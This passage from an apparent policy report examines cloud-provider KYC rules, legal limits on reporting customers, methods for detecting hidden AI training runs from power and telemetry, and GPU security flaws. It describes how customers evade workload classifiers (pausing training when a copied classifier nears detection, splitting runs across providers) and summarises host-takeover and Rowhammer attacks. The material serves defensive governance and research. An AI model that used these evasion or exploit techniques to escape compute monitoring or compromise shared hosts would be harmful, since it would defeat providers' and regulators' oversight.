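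IST also wanted BIS to specify minimum elements for an ADP and to give a provider a chance to correct faults before losing its exemption. Otherwise, a provider that lost its exemption could suddenly be in violation of the law because it had no CIP. These requests seem reasonable and would take BIS little effort. A license condition that rewards good security needs the same protections, because few companies will invest in an alternative that the regulator can withdraw without warning.

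The consortium is a more ambitious idea. Kelly and Saade propose that providers use federated learning to detect attacks spread over several clouds. Each company trains a copy of a shared detection model on its own records and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them and returns an improved version. In one experiment they cite, participants' detection of malicious web addresses improved by 8% to 15% on average.

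This would be harder for cloud abuse, because the companies would first have to agree on how to record it. One provider may log a "suspicious login" where another logs a "new device". A malicious or compromised member could also feed the shared model false data. Kelly and Saade would therefore start with a much simpler exchange of tips and methods between the companies' fraud teams. Small neoclouds could benefit from that within months, whereas the federated system might take years.

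### False names and real money

The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of industry members who advise the president, concluded in September 2023 that the KYC requirement in Executive Order 13984 would be unlikely to reduce foreign attackers' abuse of US infrastructure. It also warned of friction with allies, whose help the United States needs against the same attackers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting companies, data centers and domain registries, quoted NSTAC's finding when it asked BIS to withdraw the proposal.

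The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, says in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* that attackers could get around the checks by paying with stolen cards, hiding behind a chain of shell companies or buying accounts that someone else had already verified. It cites Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who used valid accounts and kept their access to some victims' systems for at least five years. Attackers could also pose as Americans, because the rule would not apply to an account if the provider determined that the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. IST's comments therefore predict more American front men and more invented American customers with US internet addresses.

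BIS had foreseen this problem and required "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a US person. But ITIF and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition both object that a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking the American ones too. In practice, the rule could therefore lead providers to check every customer. NSTAC preferred to address abuse from any source, because it knew of no consistent way to separate foreign from domestic attackers quickly and accurately.

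These are strong objections to relying on a CIP against hackers who need a cheap server for a few days. Even in those cases, the records might help investigators, which was one of the rule's stated purposes. An account opened under a false identity can still share a payment card or an internet address with other accounts.

The objections are weaker for large rentals of AI computing power. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 1,024 accelerators for 30 days costs about $1.5 million, which is more than a stolen credit card will cover. The customer usually needs a contract, a bank and a representative to negotiate, all of which the provider can check. A determined company can still hire a convincing intermediary, but it has to trust them with a great deal of money, and a provider with a few dozen such customers can investigate each one properly.

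### Customers who might leave

ITIF and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition warn that honest foreign customers might move to foreign clouds. ITIF expects long delays while US providers manually and remotely check business registrations from around the world, in many languages. Customers may also dislike a US company collecting identity papers that hackers could steal, or reporting their AI projects to the US government. Some foreign governments already favor local providers for similar reasons. ITIF gives the example of France's SecNumCloud security label, whose rules effectively exclude US companies.

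If customers did leave, the United States would lose sales and could also lose track of some attackers, who would rent from less cooperative companies. The proposal only partly addressed these risks. Its definition of a provider excluded foreign subsidiaries of US providers, which might have kept some business within US-owned companies but would also have created a gap in coverage. The duty to weigh competitive harm applied only to special measures.

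The number of customers who would leave is hard to estimate and probably depends on what they rent. Someone who wants a small virtual server can find one almost anywhere. Advanced accelerators are harder to replace, and US export law applies to American chips even in foreign data centers, so moving abroad may not free a customer from US rules. Kelly and Saade hope that foreign providers would eventually join the consortium, which would leave attackers with fewer places to go. Common standards among allied countries would also keep more customers from leaving than a weaker US rule would.

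### Scope, standards and cost

BIS deliberately defined IaaS broadly. The definition covers any service that supplies processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which a customer can run software that is "not predefined". The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objects that the meaning of "not predefined" is unclear. On some readings, the definition would include blogging sites, and anyone starting a blog would have to pass an identity check.

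BIS added to the problem in its commentary by counting proxy services, which relay customers' traffic, and content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to readers. Customers generally cannot install an operating system on either, so they do not seem to fit the definition. BIS had a reason to cover them, since attackers use such services to hide, but it should have named them in the rule and explained what their operators could realistically check. For a baseline aimed at AI computing power, it would be simpler to define the regulated service by the accelerators it rents out, though this would miss the ordinary servers that hackers use as relays.

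The coalition also complains that the standards of a "risk-based" program and a "reasonable belief" give providers no clear way to know whether they comply. Faced with large fines, careful companies would collect too much information, and small ones would live with the uncertainty. BIS could reply that some companies had asked for flexibility. In the 2021 consultation, several commenters wanted a risk-based approach that they could adjust to new threats.

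One solution is to combine a flexible duty with a few fixed ones and a safe harbor, a set of steps that protects a provider from punishment if a customer deceives it despite them. The coalition asked for safe harbors and for permission to rely on customers' own statements about the AI models they train. Those statements would be a poor safeguard by themselves, because a customer with something to hide would sign a false one.

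The two sides disagree widely about the cost. BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies and cost them between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total. The upper figures assume that every telecommunications reseller in the country also resells cloud services, which BIS thought unlikely. BIS allowed 20 minutes for each identity check, which the coalition puts at $39. The coalition contrasts this with a survey of global banks that spent between $500 and $4,500 on each KYC review. A provider with 10,000 new foreign customers a year would pay $390,000 on BIS's assumption and between $5 million and $45 million on the banks' figures.

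The true figure probably lies between the two estimates. Twenty minutes may be enough to identify a person with a passport and a bank card, but not to trace the owners of a company registered in three countries. Banks' reviews, however, go well beyond what a CIP requires. BIS also admitted that it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits, so it was unclear whether they justified even the lower cost. ITIF wanted any final rule to include a review of whether it had deterred attackers or merely changed their methods. Such a review would be a sensible part of any new baseline.

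### What a provider may tell the government

A provider that knows who its customer is may still be unable to tell the authorities. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA) generally prohibits cloud providers that serve the public from volunteering a customer's name, address or usage records to a government body. A provider may disclose these records if the customer consents or the government uses legal process, such as a subpoena or a warrant. It may also do so when it has to protect its own rights or property, or when it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens someone's life or safety.

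These exceptions cover many of the cases that worry cloud companies. To protect its property, for example, a provider can report people who steal its services. Suspected front companies are a harder case. If a provider suspects that a customer in a third country is really working for a Chinese company, the exceptions for theft and danger to life don't apply. Without consent or a subpoena, the provider may have no clear right to share its suspicion and name the customer.

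The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 helps only a little. It protects companies that share information about cyber threats, such as the address of an attacking server or a sample of malware, but a barred company that quietly trains a model is not obviously a cyber threat. ITIF explains that companies must follow set procedures and remove certain personal information before sharing, and that the act does not protect them from foreign laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Congress also gave the act an expiry date, originally September 30, 2025, so a lasting duty should not depend on it.

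ITIF doubted that the reports BIS proposed fit any of ECPA's exceptions. It also rejected the comparison with banks, which must report suspicious transactions. A bank sees the transaction itself and has legal protection when it reports, whereas a cloud provider generally cannot see what a customer is computing and has no equivalent protection. A regulator could avoid part of the problem with a license condition requiring the operator to obtain customers' consent to such reports in its contracts. Courts, especially in Europe, might then have to decide whether a line in the small print counts as real consent.

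ECPA is much less strict about customer records shared between private companies, as long as the records exclude the contents of communications. That makes a consortium of providers easier to set up without government members. Kelly and Saade would exclude agencies as standing members partly because a court might treat the companies as agents of the government if officials steered their searches. Constitutional limits on government searches could then apply to the companies. Kelly and Saade would instead give the consortium a separate channel for sending credible cases to the authorities and receiving tips from them.

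### The Cloud Security Act and the state of the rule

On June 30, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, proposed to change the law on reporting. Their bill is H.R. 9546, the *Cloud Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The announcement, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026), describes how a Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip can get around the export rules by renting one from an American cloud provider.

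Accounts of the bill conflict. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that it would amend existing law to let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) describes mandatory KYC rules and quotes Moolenaar saying that the bill would require providers to verify users' identities. The most likely explanation is that the bill had two versions. A draft that Gottheimer prepared in January (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have required US cloud companies to find out whether certain foreign entities were using US data centers to train AI models. Ripon Advance's description closely follows that draft's wording and says that the bill had no title or number yet.

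If the June bill is voluntary, it would solve the problem of the suspected front company only for a provider that wants to report it. A provider earning $1.5 million a month from a customer has an obvious reason not to ask many questions. The January draft would have required providers to identify their customers even so. The two proposals would work better together, because identifying customers is of limited use to the government if providers cannot report what they find.

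The House record still listed the bill as introduced, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027. Trump rescinded Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had been the explicit basis for the training reports and for most of the duties on foreign resellers. He left his own Executive Order 13984 unchanged, as Kelly and Saade noted in February 2025, so the Commerce Department still appears to have instructions to write rules on identity checks, special measures and exemptions.

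BIS does not seem to have finalized the proposed rule. Gottheimer drafted a KYC bill in January 2026, which he would have had less reason to do if a KYC rule had been in force. In November 2026 BIS acted on remote access through export licenses instead, and some senators want it to do more. CBS News' *Cotton presses Bessent to close U.S. data center loophole for Chinese firms* reports that Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, arguing that the protection of advanced American technology should not depend on where a data center is located.

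## Recognizing large AI training runs without reading customer data

A rule that makes cloud providers report large training runs, such as the one BIS proposed in 2024, works only if providers can recognize those runs. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues argue that providers can do this using mostly data they already have, without opening a customer's code, training data or models. The provider would estimate how many operations a customer's job took (compute accounting) and identify what type of job it was (workload classification). Experiments from 2026 support much of this. But when a customer wants to hide a job, the provider can probably judge its size far more reliably than its type.

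### Four roles for providers

The proposal builds on a KYC scheme that Egan and Heim put forward in 2023. The US government would set a compute threshold, measured in total operations. Providers would identify every customer above it, keep records, watch for fraud and report customers who fit high-risk profiles. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and revise the threshold as training methods improved. Egan and Heim preferred this to banning Chinese customers from American clouds, because a provider can switch off rented chips at any time, whereas nobody can recall exported ones, and because a ban could push Chinese developers toward other suppliers.

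Heim and colleagues expanded this into four roles for cloud providers, those of securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. A record keeper need not analyze its records unless an incident or a legal request gives it a reason to. A verifier checks a customer's claims against its own measurements, such as a claim to have trained several small models rather than one large one. An enforcer can slow, limit or stop a customer's work, or withhold a large cluster until the customer shows that it has notified the government.

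Providers already keep records, guard their sites and close accounts. Verification is new, and it is difficult. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider start by listing the few types of cluster it offers that could train a leading model efficiently. It would run known workloads on them, record the patterns, and use those patterns to set thresholds or train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories. Customers who rented such a cluster would declare its purpose. The provider would check the declaration automatically and follow up when the result was unclear.

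The scheme assumes that the provider is independent of the customer. But Google trains models in its own data centers, and other leading developers have close financial ties to their cloud providers. For these cases, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections.

### Estimating the size of a run

One formula gives the size of a training run:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

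Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Large runs lose time moving data between chips, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. The usual threshold in these debates is 10²⁶ operations, the size above which Biden's now-rescinded Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs. Nvidia's H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a run at the threshold would need:

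- Useful speed of one chip: 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations per second
- Chip-seconds: 10²⁶ / (3.96 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.53 × 10¹¹
- Chip-days: 2.53 × 10¹¹ / 86,400 ≈ 2.93 million
- Days on 16,000 chips: 2.93 million / 16,000 ≈ 183

At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million. Few customers can spend that much, so a provider looking for such runs can ignore almost all of its customers.

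Heim and colleagues give a larger cluster size for the same threshold, about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilization. But if each chip is rated at 989 trillion operations per second, about 38,000 would be enough at the same duration and utilization. A regulator who used the larger figure would miss smaller clusters that could reach the threshold.

Even at peak speed, 16,000 H100s would need 73 days to perform 10²⁶ operations on 16-bit numbers, or about half as long on 8-bit numbers. A customer who rented 16,000 of them for a month therefore cannot have completed a training run of that size on that cluster, regardless of the software they used.

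A total above the threshold does not prove that the customer trained one large model, because they may have trained twenty small ones or served millions of users. Power readings can narrow the estimate of how much computing took place, since an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computing that a given power record allows.

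### How training differs from other work

An AI model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. In each training step, the chips run a batch of data through the model (the forward pass), calculate how each parameter should change (the backward pass) and update the parameters. Inference, which means using a finished model, needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much computing as running the model on it, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

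This difference affects several things that a provider can measure:

- *Power.* In a large run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, describe the result as a regular rise and fall in the cluster's power draw, about once a second. Inference has no such common rhythm, because users' requests arrive at random and the mix of work keeps changing.
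- *Network traffic.* Training produces heavy, regular traffic between servers and usually little traffic with the internet. Inference involves a constant exchange with outside users.
- *Chip use.* A large training run keeps the chips busy at a fairly constant level for weeks. Inference follows demand, and generating text often depends more on the speed of a chip's memory than on its processing cores.

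Non-AI workloads vary more. Cryptocurrency mining keeps every chip busy but needs hardly any traffic between servers. A large scientific simulation is harder to tell from training because it can combine a steady load with regular cycles and heavy traffic between servers.

### Experiments with classifiers

In 2024 Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy after training on an MIT dataset of more than 3,000 workloads. But researchers had generated most such data themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting a lawful customer to the government. Earlier work also paid little attention to customers who disguise what they are doing, but four studies from 2026 tested disguises.

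Rahman and Tajdari collected nine readings from the chips once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training, retrained the classifier on them and then invented new ones. The disguises included mixing training with inference, slowing the chips down and imitating cryptocurrency mining. In the last round, they designed disguises using knowledge of how the classifier worked. One placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training filled less than half of each. Another ran a copy of the classifier and paused training whenever the estimated probability of training reached 30%. Such disguises evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time, but once retrained on a disguise, the classifier detected it every time.

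For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a clamp-on probe to measure the current in an Nvidia H200's power cables. They recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. The clearest sign of training was the brief dip in power caused by the parameter update. The disguise that was hardest to detect hid short bursts of low-rank adaptation (LoRA) among inference. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that changes only a small share of the parameters, so the update is very short. An extra rule for detecting the dip caught most of the runs that their classifier had missed.

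Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, but gave the detector examples of only the customer's declared work and none of training. The detector raised an alarm at anything else, typically within three seconds of the start of hidden training.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power draw of a whole data center. Their program tracks the cycle of training steps even when the cycle's speed drifts, and needs only two power readings a second.

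| Study | Data | Ordinary work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% of other work wrongly flagged as training | 95.2% detected on average for unfamiliar disguises; 43–87% for unfamiliar tricks by a hider who knew the classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings of one GPU | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
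| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings of one GPU | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | Strongest disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but at least 87% of runs were detectable over a day |

These results are encouraging, but none comes from a real cluster of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at once. They detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several GPUs, which suggests that large runs may be easier to recognize than small ones. Kimpson recorded only one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, so the test included less than half an hour of real inference. Kimpson also did not test the detector against people who adapt their methods to evade it.

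A provider should not act on a single reading. A lawful inference server produces 2,880 thirty-second windows a day, and the provider would wrongly flag 88 of them if Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate applied evenly. Kimpson's detector raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows look wrong. A provider looking for a run of 10²⁶ operations could wait for days of consistent evidence, since the run would probably last for months.

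### Readings that a customer can falsify

Rahman and Tajdari assume that a tenant controls its own programs but not the server's operating system. That assumption fails on bare metal, where a tenant with root access could falsify the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores one way to detect whether a chip is busy without trusting its software, by timing calculations and memory access.

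An external power sensor avoids the problem. Gargiulo and Kulp designed theirs for an inspector who distrusts the company running the chips. A provider that distrusts a tenant has an easier task, because it owns the power supply and can install the sensor itself. Fitting a probe to every GPU would be expensive, but if the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues holds up in a real data center, the provider could instead use a meter for each rack or building, which would cost much less.

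Kimpson's method has a different weakness, since the customer may tamper with the recording of its declared work. The detector used about 28 minutes of recordings to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to them, the detector missed a hidden run that it had previously caught in full, and nothing indicated the failure. The provider would therefore have to supervise the recording and repeat it whenever the customer's permitted work changed. This seems impractical for a general cloud, where customers change their software all the time, but it is more realistic for a cluster that a license restricts to a few declared uses.

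### What a disguise costs

A determined customer can probably deceive a classifier for a while, but doing so wastes computing power. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours. Kimpson and colleagues found only one disguise that beat their program, drastically varying the amount of work in each step. In small training tests, this disguise took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. If the $140 million run needed the same proportion of extra computing, the disguise would add between $131 million and $375 million to its cost.

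That would deter most companies, though perhaps not a government. It would hardly deter someone who only wants to fine-tune a small model for a few hundred dollars.

Disguising a training run also does not reduce how much computing a customer must rent. Seferis and Fist (2026) point out in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that fake activity can only add to the computing a run requires. A provider that counts chip-hours will still notice a very large job, even if it mistakes training for inference.

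### Splitting a run

A customer can disguise the size of a training run by splitting it into smaller parts. This is called "structuring", a term from banking, where criminals break up large payments to avoid reports to the authorities. An AI developer could train a model for a month in one account, save it and continue training it in another. It could also rent several clusters at once and have them exchange updates.

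Seferis and Fist propose that each provider flag any job that exceeds a limit on total operations, operations per second or bandwidth between servers. They suggest setting the first limit at about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold. Providers would report flagged jobs to each other or to a central body, which would add up each customer's jobs, including simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the total or the combined speed were too high, inspectors would look more closely.

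The speed limit is useful against customers who spread a run over time. At 40% utilization, a customer with fewer than about 2,700 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, and by then the model would probably be out of date.

Suppose a customer divides the 16,000-chip run equally among ten providers. Each supplies 1,600 chips for 183 days and records about 10²⁵ operations. No single provider has a reportable run, and 1,600 chips is within the range of the most common cluster sizes. But each job exceeds the limit of 10²⁴, so the central body could add them up if it knew they belonged to the same customer. If the customer used ten front companies, the body would have to discover their common owner or notice the data passing between the clusters. Splitting a run across accounts at one provider is much riskier for the customer, because that provider can compare the accounts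 itself.

Seferis and Fist argue for their method but do not test it. They assume that fewer than ten providers could host a leading training run, but that small number matters less if a customer can spread a run across the smaller clusters of many neoclouds. The method also requires providers in different countries to share reports, which Seferis and Fist regard as mainly a political problem.

The method could fail if the parts of a run barely had to communicate. Clusters that train one model together normally exchange updates after every step, which requires extremely fast links. Newer training methods exchange updates much less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, whose participants synchronized only once every 38 minutes. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, a full update would be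 200 gigabytes. Sending one every 38 minutes would average 0.7 gigabits per second, and that traffic could be mistaken for ordinary backups.

Seferis and Fist doubt that such methods are ready for the largest models, since the experiments they cite used models of at most a billion parameters. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, takes the risk more seriously and recommends registering clusters above a certain speed or memory size, tracking chips and encouraging whistleblowers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, consider capping the bandwidth between chips so that a cluster can serve users but cannot take part in large-scale training. A provider could impose such a cap because it runs the network, but training methods that need less communication would make the cap less effective too.

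Some customers will stay below the threshold without splitting up their training runs, because training a model of a given ability takes less computing each year. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better algorithms reduce the amount needed to about a third of the previous year's level. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* adds that a foreign adversary could rent chips for many small tasks, freeing its own chips for training. It recommends also monitoring trends in smaller rentals, because a search for large runs would miss these tasks.

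### What encryption leaves visible

Some newer chips can encrypt their memory so that even the provider cannot read it. This would stop a provider from inspecting a customer's code, but the methods above do not require such inspection. As on bare metal, the provider would still have its records of orders, hours, power draw and network traffic, but it might lose some of the more detailed readings from inside the server.

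None of the four 2026 experiments reports a test with encrypted memory. Encryption can slow the movement of data, so a classifier trained on unencrypted workloads might be less accurate on encrypted ones. Encryption would affect the estimate of total operations less, because that estimate depends mainly on billing records.

Heim and colleagues hope that attestation on the same hardware will eventually let an honest customer prove that it ran a particular safety test or did not train on a particular dataset.

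### What the type of work reveals about intent

Even a perfect classifier would reveal little about a customer's intentions. A university and a barred company produce the same pattern of power use if they train the same model on the same chips, so the provider still has to investigate the customer.

Classification is most useful for checking what customers say they are doing. If a company rents a cluster to run a chatbot but appears to spend two months training, the provider has good reason to ask why. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a developer using spare capacity at night to fine-tune its models. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation but does not establish a violation.

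### When misuse needs only inference

The argument for watching training is that more computing has generally produced more capable models, and new dangers are likely to appear first in the largest ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that more capable models are likely to have unexpected dangerous abilities. A provider can also detect a large run before anyone uses the finished model. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) acknowledges that reporting rules of this kind rely heavily on computing power as a proxy for risk.

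It is a poor proxy for many crimes, because a criminal can use a model that someone else has trained. Suppose a fraudster rents one server with eight H100s for a day and runs a freely available model with 100 billion parameters at 10% utilization. The model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word:

- Operations in a day: 8 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.1 × 86,400 ≈ 6.8 × 10¹⁹
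- Tokens: 6.8 × 10¹⁹ / (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 340 million

That is enough to write more than a million phishing emails of 300 tokens each, and it uses less than a millionth of the computing in a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Storm-2139's customers did not need to train a model either.

Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme. Heim and colleagues suggest that the amount of computing used for inference can show how many copies of a model are running and how fast. This might help a provider notice an unexpectedly large group of AI agents, but a popular lawful app could look the same.

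The line between training and inference is also becoming less clear. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that regulators may no longer be able to rely on it as fine-tuning becomes more powerful and models gain ability from extra computing during use. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from those that score well, so much of the training consists of inference. The tests by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp mainly covered conventional training and fine-tuning, so their accuracy figures may not apply to reinforcement learning runs. A count of total operations would include both training and inference, so it seems safer to base a reporting duty on how much computing power a customer rents, and to treat the apparent type of work as a reason to ask questions.

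## Flaws in shared GPU servers and how to harden them

Monitoring may detect one tenant's attack on another too late to prevent harm. A successful intruder could copy another company's AI model within minutes and might then take over the whole cluster. Hardening should make such attacks fail, or at least confine them to one machine.

### The Nvidia container flaws

Providers commonly let containers use GPUs by installing Nvidia's Container Toolkit on the host, the machine whose operating system the containers share. When a container starts, the toolkit runs on the host with high privileges and connects the container to the GPU. It does some of this work before the container's usual restrictions take effect, so a flaw in the toolkit can give a customer control of the host.

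The cloud security company Wiz found two such mistakes. It reported the first, listed as CVE-2024-0132 in a public catalog of security flaws, to Nvidia on September 1, 2024. The toolkit checked certain files in the container image, the package of software from which a container starts, but did not make sure they were unchanged when it used them. An attacker could use a malicious image to read all of the host's files and then take full control of the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the second flaw, CVE-2025-23266. A program that the toolkit ran with high privileges accepted settings from the customer's image, which could also give the customer full control of the host.

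Both flaws have a severity score of 9 out of 10, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover* for the first and Wiz for the second. Wiz estimated that the first affected more than 35% of cloud environments and, according to TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk*, that the second affected 37%.

Those percentages overstate how many customers were in serious danger. A company that runs only its own containers on its own machines is at little risk from either flaw, unless it downloads a malicious image. The danger was greatest at providers that let customers run their own containers on shared GPU servers. Wiz identified several cloud providers where an attacker could have used the first flaw, and at some of them the attacker could have taken over an entire cluster shared by several tenants. Amazon's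 container service was among the affected products, and the company released updated versions within weeks (Wiz (2024)).

Nvidia released a fix for the first flaw, version 1.16.2, on September 26, 2024, but it was incomplete, as Trend Micro, another security company, also warned customers. Only version 1.17.4 completed the fix, so a provider that installed the September patch promptly and then stopped updating would have remained exposed. For the second flaw, Nvidia issued version 1.17.8 in July 2025 and told customers who could not update immediately how to turn off the faulty feature. Three days after Nvidia's bulletin, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of this flaw but rated its potential technical impact as "total" (CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025)).

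A year later, Nanos and colleagues could still use the second flaw at several providers. A regulator can easily require minimum software versions and check them, and these findings suggest it should. But a provider cannot install a patch until the vendor has written one, and the first patch may not work. Wiz therefore advises providers to assume a container has an undiscovered flaw and to put at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine, behind it.

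### Data left in GPU memory

Programs on a GPU keep intermediate results in a small, fast area called local memory. On some GPUs, a program could read what another program had left there. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes how an attacker could use this flaw to listen in on another user's conversation with a language model.

The flaw appeared on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, but tests did not find it on Nvidia's, according to CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. SecurityWeek reports that it also affected some GPUs from Imagination Technologies. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT running a model with 7 billion parameters, about 5.5 megabytes leaked each time the GPU ran a program (Wccftech's *AMD, Apple & Qualcomm GPUs Reportedly Faced With a New Vulnerability*). The model would take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so one leak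 could contain only a tiny part of it. A chatbot's reply is much smaller, so private conversations are the more obvious target.

The vendors responded at different speeds. SC Media reports that Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 processors, while a MacBook Air with an M2 remained vulnerable when the researchers retested it in January 2024. Qualcomm had updated the firmware for some of its GPUs, and Imagination had released a fixed driver. AMD planned to release mitigations in March.

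Most of the devices named in these accounts are phones, tablets and personal computers, but the researchers thought data centers might be affected too. The flaw also shows why a provider can't rely only on wiping a GPU when a customer leaves. If two customers take turns on a GPU during the same hour, the GPU or its driver has to clear the memory each time they switch, and the provider depends on the chip's vendor for that.

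### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in rows of cells. Rowhammer attacks access some rows so rapidly that charge leaks from neighboring rows and changes bits there, so an attacker can alter a victim's data without accessing it directly. Researchers had studied these attacks on ordinary computer memory for more than a decade before a University of Toronto team showed that they also work on Nvidia GPUs.

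In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that some clouds also rent out. They found none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. A single flip in the right place reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. According to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*, Nvidia advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC). ECC stores extra bits with each block of data so the GPU can correct one flipped bit and detect two.

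The team next moved from damaging data to stealing it. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) aimed bit flips at the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program may use. On an A6000 with ECC off, an ordinary program could then read other programs' memory and copy their cryptographic keys and language-model weights. It could also take over the host, even with the input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) switched on to restrict which host memory the GPU could reach. Google paid the team a $600 reward, and Nvidia replied that it might update its security notice.

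It was realistic to assume that ECC was off, because Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 or A4000 GPUs with it off by default. ECC can slow these GPUs by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of their memory, so customers unaware of Rowhammer may prefer to leave it off.

The team's next attack, described in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), accessed the chosen rows much more intensively and worked even with ECC on. With ECC off, it produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The A6000 was the only card the team could test with ECC on, because the provider that rented them the others did not let customers enable ECC. Flips that ECC could not correct crashed the A6000 about once an hour. If each crash took 18 minutes to repair, the server would be offline about 23% of the time. Within 18 hours, the card had recorded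 enough faults to qualify for replacement as defective.

The same attack also gave an ordinary program control of the host. Preparation took about four days and the final stage about two minutes. Turning on the IOMMU made the takeover harder, because it then required three flips in one small block of data, and the researchers found only one suitable case. Without the IOMMU, they could use some of the much more common double flips.

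The type of memory also matters. The vulnerable cards use GDDR6. Tom's Hardware reports that two related attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, were tested on 25 GPUs with GDDR6, and most were vulnerable. But GPUThor caused no bit flips on newer GDDR6 cards, such as the L4 and L40, or on the A30, a server GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The H100s in many large training clusters also use HBM. Rowhammer therefore seems to be a bigger problem for companies that rent out cheap workstation GPUs than for the operators of the largest clusters, at least for now. Server GPUs from the A100 onward can limit a crash to the program that caused it, but their ECC is about as strong as the workstation cards', so an attacker who managed to flip three bits at once might still be able to take over.

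Nvidia issued a new notice on August 21, 2026. It recommends turning on ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing how customers share GPUs, according to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares scientific computing. A driver update cannot fully solve a problem in the hardware. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the researchers behind the attack also advise against sharing one GPU among customers who do not trust each other. They scheduled the release of their attack code for November 15.

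Error monitoring is worth requiring because it takes few resources, but a provider should not rely on it. Lin and colleagues found that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and that rare triple bit flips may leave no record.

### Firmware changes that outlast a tenant

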